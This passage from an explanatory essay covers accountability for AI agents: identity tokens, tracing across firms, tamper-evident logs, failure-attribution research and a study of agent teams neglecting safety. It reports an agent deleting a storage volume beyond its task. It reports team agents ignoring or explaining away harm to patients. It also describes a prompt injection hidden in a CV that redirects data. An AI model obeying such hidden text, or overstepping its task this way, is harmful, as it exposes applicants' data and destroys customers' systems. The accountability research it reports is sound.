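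Salesforce's servers received valid tokens that customers had approved for Drift. An "act" entry in those tokens would have wrongly named Drift as the current actor. The tokens showed that each customer had permitted Drift to read its data, but not who was reading it. Google linked the theft to a group probably based in China, while the extortion group ShinyHunters made a competing claim, according to the security company Field Effect.

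Better tokens would have helped. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program to prove that it also holds a private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. But intruders inside a vendor's systems may be able to steal the key too. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by August, but the thieves had also taken refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new ones.

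Neither measure helps when an attacker manipulates the real agent. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a CV, and B's agent obeys it and sends all 200 applications to an outside address. The agent uses its own token and key, so every credential is valid. Enterprise Security Tech's report on guidance from CISA and partner agencies describes the same danger, in which a compromised agent can approve payments or change contracts while its audit log entries look legitimate.

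If someone used a stolen token for B's agent to order background checks from D, the token would identify A's recruiter, who had done nothing, and A might receive D's bill and the applicants' complaints. Chan and colleagues warn about such false accusations and say that IDs should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. A court could reasonably presume that the named agent acted, provided that A could rebut this with B's records, but a customer without access to those records would find that very difficult.

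### The privacy objection

Giving agents IDs would also make it easier to watch the people behind them. Suppose a parent's assistant uses one ID to vet a babysitter, book a doctor and ask about a divorce lawyer. Any two of those businesses could compare records and learn that they had dealt with the same household. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies that track people across websites. They add that advertisers could try to influence a particular person's agent, businesses could refuse service to people with poorly rated IDs, and governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent.

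Chan and colleagues respond that IDs should be requested only in some situations. They think the case for IDs is strongest when an agent makes large payments or contacts people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This would exempt much everyday browsing, but not the parent's assistant when it phones the doctor. They also acknowledge that once IDs exist, there may be pressure to attach more information to them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists when an ID should identify the user as an open research question.

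Another reply is to put less information in the token. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the necessary data and allow a pseudonym for the user. The court-records service does not need the recruiter's email address, so A could use a code that only A can trace to a person. Prasad and colleagues go further and define an option that discloses only the current actor. That would protect B's customer list, but it would also hide B and A from anyone later trying to trace a false conviction back from the records service. D or the authorization server would have to keep the full history somewhere else.

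The privacy objection is fairly weak for companies. A has little claim to anonymity when it investigates someone's criminal record, and the European Commission already expects, in its guidelines, that an agent will tell people whom it acts for. A token that identifies the employer and replaces the recruiter's name with a code would satisfy the regulator, the applicant and D.

Private individuals have more to lose, and pseudonyms only partly protect them. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same user, so that the doctor and the lawyer cannot compare records. But under OpenID Connect, the company that issues the tokens, such as Google, could still see every service the parent's agent contacts. South and colleagues therefore discuss verifiable credentials, signed statements that a service can check without relying on one central company. A user can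 also disclose only part of a credential, such as the fact that an adult authorised the agent. Stolen credentials of this kind are harder to cancel at scale, but that matters less if they are valid for only a few minutes.

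## Logs, and finding which agent caused a failure

A signed token can show that vendor B's agent had permission to order a background check on the rejected applicant, but not what date of birth the agent sent, what firm D's agent found, or how a possible match came to be treated as a conviction. Those facts are in the firms' logs. To find them, somebody first has to work out which entries in several separate logs concern application 118.

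### How a trace is built

A trace links those entries through a shared identifier, a random number that the program starting the task generates and passes along with every call. Each program records its own steps as spans. A span contains a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. Anyone who collects all the spans can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the task as a tree, with the recruiter's request at the root.

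This works across companies only if their software writes the identifiers in the same way. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that sets standards for the web, defines a line of text called "traceparent" that travels with each web request. When B's agent calls D's agent, the line might be:

```
traceparent: 00-5d1f9a0c7e3b48d2a6c4f08b1e97d335-d4e07b3196c2a85f-01
```

The "00" is the version of the format. The long number identifies the whole trace, and the shorter one identifies B's span for this call. The "01" means B may have recorded the call. When D's agent calls the court-records service, it should keep the long number and replace the shorter one with the identifier of its own span.

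A2A messages are web requests, so they can carry this line unchanged. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has documented a convention that puts the line in a metadata field inside the message. The project kept the name "traceparent" because traces would break if each developer chose a different name.

The identifiers do not describe the steps, but OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, supplies names for each type of step. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a call to an agent has the operation name "invoke_agent", and its span can include the agent's name, version and model. A tool call is "execute_tool" and a call to a language model is "chat". Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent record the "invoke_agent" span and the called agent record its own work under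 its own name, so that the handover appears as a separate step.

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were still in development on 21 August and had no official release. Two firms that both follow them may therefore label the same step differently.

### Where the hiring agent's trace breaks

The log entries for application 118 might look like this, with invented details and shortened identifiers:

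| Trace | Span | Parent | Recorded by | Operation | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5d1f | a1 | None | B | invoke_agent hiring-agent | 10:01:00 |
| 5d1f | b2 | a1 | B | execute_tool get_application | 10:03:12 |
| 5d1f | c3 | b2 | E | Fetch file 118 | 10:03:12 |
| 5d1f | d4 | a1 | B | invoke_agent background-check | 10:03:58 |
| 8e20 | e5 | None | D | Handle request | 10:03:59 |
| 8e20 | f6 | e5 | D | execute_tool search_convictions | 10:04:01 |
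| 8e20 | 07 | e5 | D | chat (compare the names) | 10:04:03 |
| 5d1f | 18 | a1 | B | chat (rank the applicants) | 10:04:20 |
| 5d1f | 29 | a1 | B | execute_tool send_email | 10:04:31 |

The trace breaks between d4 and e5 because D's software started a new one. A search of every firm's logs for 5d1f would find nothing from D. If D had continued B's trace, row e5 would start with 5d1f and give d4 as its parent.

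The table also records no failed steps for an engineer to find. OpenTelemetry's error field applies only when an operation ends in an error, and here every call returned an answer.

D may have had good reasons to start a new trace. A2A's guidance for businesses only recommends that agents pass trace identifiers on. W3C lets a service restart a trace to protect privacy, although it asks services to keep restarts to a minimum. It also warns that a hostile caller could overload the service by marking every request for recording, or make its monitoring data useless by forging identifiers.

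A missing identifier is fairly easy to work around. D could log B's number beside the new one. B could also store the A2A task's ID in span d4 and ask D for everything about that task.

D might still refuse, because its product is its method of matching names and A2A lets agents keep such methods private. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional compromise: the called agent returns a list of the tools and agents it called, and the caller nests that list inside its own trace. B would then learn that D's agent had searched a court database. B might not learn why the agent treated two people as the same person, since the list covers requests and not reasoning.

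Personal data causes a different gap. W3C forbids personal information in the header, which hardly hinders an investigator, but missing span contents matter much more. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says monitoring software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user switches this on, because they are sensitive and often large. With the default settings, B's trace would show that its agent called D's agent at 10:03:58, but not the date of birth it sent or the report it received.

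For busy live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents separately and putting a reference to them in the span. B's engineers could then see the timings every day, while only an authorised investigator could open the report. Jenkins and colleagues suggest similar measures, including layered records and role-based access.

Finally, the log entries may have been deleted or never recorded. The legal requirement to keep logs for at least six months does not cover every firm in the chain. Many companies also record only a sample of their traces, for example one in a hundred, because recording everything is expensive. A sample is enough to find slow servers, but it would probably not include application 118. B can ask D to record a particular request by setting the flag at the end of the header, but D can ignore the flag.

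### Logs that reveal tampering

Even a complete log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it after a complaint. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the cloud provider each published the same deletion command, so nobody disputed it. In the hiring example, only D has a record of how its agent matched the names.

Hash chaining makes later edits detectable. It uses the same kind of short code that verifies files in a bill of materials, but the software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code together:

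*code of entry n = H(code of entry n − 1, entry n)*

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. D's log might contain these entries, with invented and shortened codes:

| Entry | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched convictions for the applicant's name | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Found one record; year of birth differs | 7c1a | e94d |
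| 3 | Reported a possible match | e94d | 20b6 |

Suppose D later changes entry 2 to "year of birth identical". The code of entry 2 becomes, say, 51f3, which no longer matches the "previous code" stored in entry 3. D can hide the mismatch by recomputing entry 3, but then the last code is no longer 20b6.

The chain therefore protects against D itself only if someone outside D already has the last code. D could include that code, 20b6, in the report it sends to B. B learns nothing about D's methods from these four characters, or from the 64 of a real SHA-256 code. If a court later orders D to disclose its log, anyone can recompute the chain and compare the result with B's copy.

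Hash chaining does not ensure that D records the truth. D's software could leave out the difference in the year of birth, and the chain would preserve the incomplete entry. D could also delete the whole log, although B's copy of the code would be evidence that a log had existed.

### Finding the decisive step

Even with a complete trace, somebody still has to find the mistake in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could do this task, which they called automated failure attribution.

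They define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let *τ* be the record of a run and *Z(τ)* its result, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, and adjust the later steps accordingly. Call the corrected run *τ*(*i*,*t*). The mistake was decisive if

*Z(τ)* = 1 and *Z(τ*(*i*,*t*)*)* = 0.

If several mistakes meet this test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

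The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Software designed all the systems except Magentic-One, which engineers built by hand. The agents were trying to answer difficult questions that required, for example, searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

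Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains.

The all-at-once method was the most accurate at identifying the agent that caused a failure, with 53.5% correct, while step-by-step was the most accurate at identifying the step, with only 14.2% correct.

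Seeing the whole log helps the model identify the responsible agent, because it has to compare what all the agents did. But models have trouble finding one detail in a long text, and all-at-once picked the right step less often than random guessing. Reading one step at a time focuses the model on that detail, but it has to judge each step before seeing the consequences. Step-by-step was only slightly better than random guessing, which would have found the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all the methods was close to zero.

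The results were more useful in aggregate, because every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. This would help B decide which part of its product to repair, but it would not help the applicant, who needs to know what happened in one case.

### What newer methods and models reach

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) improved considerably on the earlier results by rerunning the failed tasks and looking for actions associated with failure. Its method identified the right agent in 57.6% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 29.4%. B could use this method in a test environment, but rerunning a real application could mean ordering another background check on the applicant.

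*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works from a single recorded run. Its system first uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from, checks whether later steps repeated or corrected it, and tries to determine which correction would have saved the task.

In one of their examples, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing the lists at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The system identified step 16 as the cause of the error, as the human experts had. A similar map of the hiring example could show whether the report was bad or B's agent misread a good one.

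Deng and colleagues also reran the older methods on newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct agents, then of correct steps. The first two columns of results use Who&When, and the last uses text cases from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro:

| Method | GPT-4o, 2025 | GLM-5.2, 2026 | GLM-5.2, Pro dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5 / 8.7 | 62.5 / 17.9 | 67.4 / 69.7 |
| Step-by-step | 32.1 / 14.2 | 46.7 / 27.2 | 66.3 / 69.0 |
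| Binary search | 40.5 / 13.6 | 54.9 / 31.5 | 60.7 / 64.3 |
| DeFA | Not tested | 72.3 / 52.7 | 85.4 / 80.3 |

The GPT-4o figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question, so the comparison between years is approximate. It still suggests that the newer model and the newer method both helped. Deng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which scored slightly lower on Who&When. They did not test the leading closed models, which might do better.

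The choice of data made an even larger difference. With the same model, all-at-once found the right step in 17.9% of cases on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, whereas researchers inserted the errors in Who&When Pro. An inserted error is probably easier to recognise, and its location is certain. *BLADE* (2026) removed data that revealed where the errors had been inserted. A real dispute looks more like Who&When, so 52.7% is the better guide to what B could expect.

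A tool with that accuracy would still save an investigator time. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of the Who&When cases, so a person could start reading there. But DeFA's answer would be a poor basis for a judgment against D, because it identified the wrong step nearly half the time.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and that models looked worse than they were because earlier tests accepted only one answer. Its test compares models' answers with several experts' views.

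The methods in Who&When also receive the full log of one system, in which the "responsible agent" is a component such as a web browser agent. But B's log doesn't record what happens inside D's system. A model reading B's log can trace the false conviction to D's report, but unless B kept the message it sent, the model can't tell whether D's agent matched the wrong person or correctly searched for a wrong date of birth.

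### Why a decisive step may be nobody's fault

Lawyers often test causation in a similar way, by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. But the claimant usually also has to show that the defendant had a duty and failed to perform it, for example by not taking reasonable care.

Suppose the applicant typed the wrong year of birth, and this led D's agent to find somebody else's conviction. Correcting the date would have saved the application, so the typing error was decisive, but few people would hold the applicant responsible for being called a fraudster. E's connector passed on exactly what it found. Whether D was at fault depends on how much checking a careful firm would do before reporting a conviction.

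The rule for choosing between several errors causes more trouble. Suppose D's agent reported a "possible match" on weak evidence, and B's agent treated it as a conviction. Correcting either error would have saved the application. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, D's error counts as the cause because it came first. A court could well consider B's error more serious, since D described its evidence honestly and B had told its agent to reject people on such evidence. B also gave that instruction before the task began, and it appears in the trace only as text that the model received, if B recorded that text at all.

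Some failures involve two errors, either of which would have caused the failure alone. D's agent might report a false conviction, while C's model separately confuses the applicant with another person who has a real one. If an investigator corrects only one error, the applicant is still rejected, so a strict version of the test finds no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by correcting the later steps as well. Only the earlier error then counts as decisive. This is convenient for a dataset, but it would be an odd reason to excuse C or B. Courts can handle such cases in other ways, including by holding both parties liable.

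*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend the formula from one agent and one step to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes. A list of contributions would be more useful to a court, because laws such as the GDPR and Colorado's new statute let several firms share responsibility. The court would still have to decide what each firm should have done.

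Attribution methods are also poor at finding omissions, because they select from steps that took place. In the PocketOS case, the decisive step would be the agent's command to delete the volume. Two omissions do not appear as steps in the agent's log: Railway had not applied its 48-hour delay to such commands, and PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere.

### Who checks the result in a team of agents

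*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions of this kind are common when agents work in teams. The study compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and its fellowship programme supported the study.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

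A team had one manager agent and eight coding agents. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

Teams usually missed more sepsis cases than single agents. The share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model did not reliably make the problem better or worse. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

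To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all of this less often. Their agents more often ignored a problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

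They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
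| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The three behaviours account for about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit, which supports the explanation that nobody in the ordinary team had taken on the job. The safety document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing the work, seems to have helped differently, by making each coder more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was most reliable. The group chat's gain was small enough to be chance.

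Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it either, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. This resembles the problem of many hands among people.

The explanation has weaker support outside the sepsis experiment. In the news experiment, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. The researchers tested no models from other companies.

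B could apply the result inside its own product by making one agent responsible for comparing each adverse report with the application and letting that agent hold back the rejection email. It could not do the same for the whole chain, because the safety lead in the study could change any file, while B's lead could not change anything on D's servers, and no manager has authority over both firms to appoint a shared lead.

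Giving every agent more freedom to intervene would be a risky substitute. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and that agents can cause harm by going beyond it. The PocketOS agent caused this kind of harm when it deleted a volume to try to fix a login problem.

A named lead would also improve the evidence. When nobody is assigned to check, the trace doesn't show that a check is missing. But if B's design requires a check before every rejection, a trace that goes straight from the ranking to the email shows that B's product skipped it.
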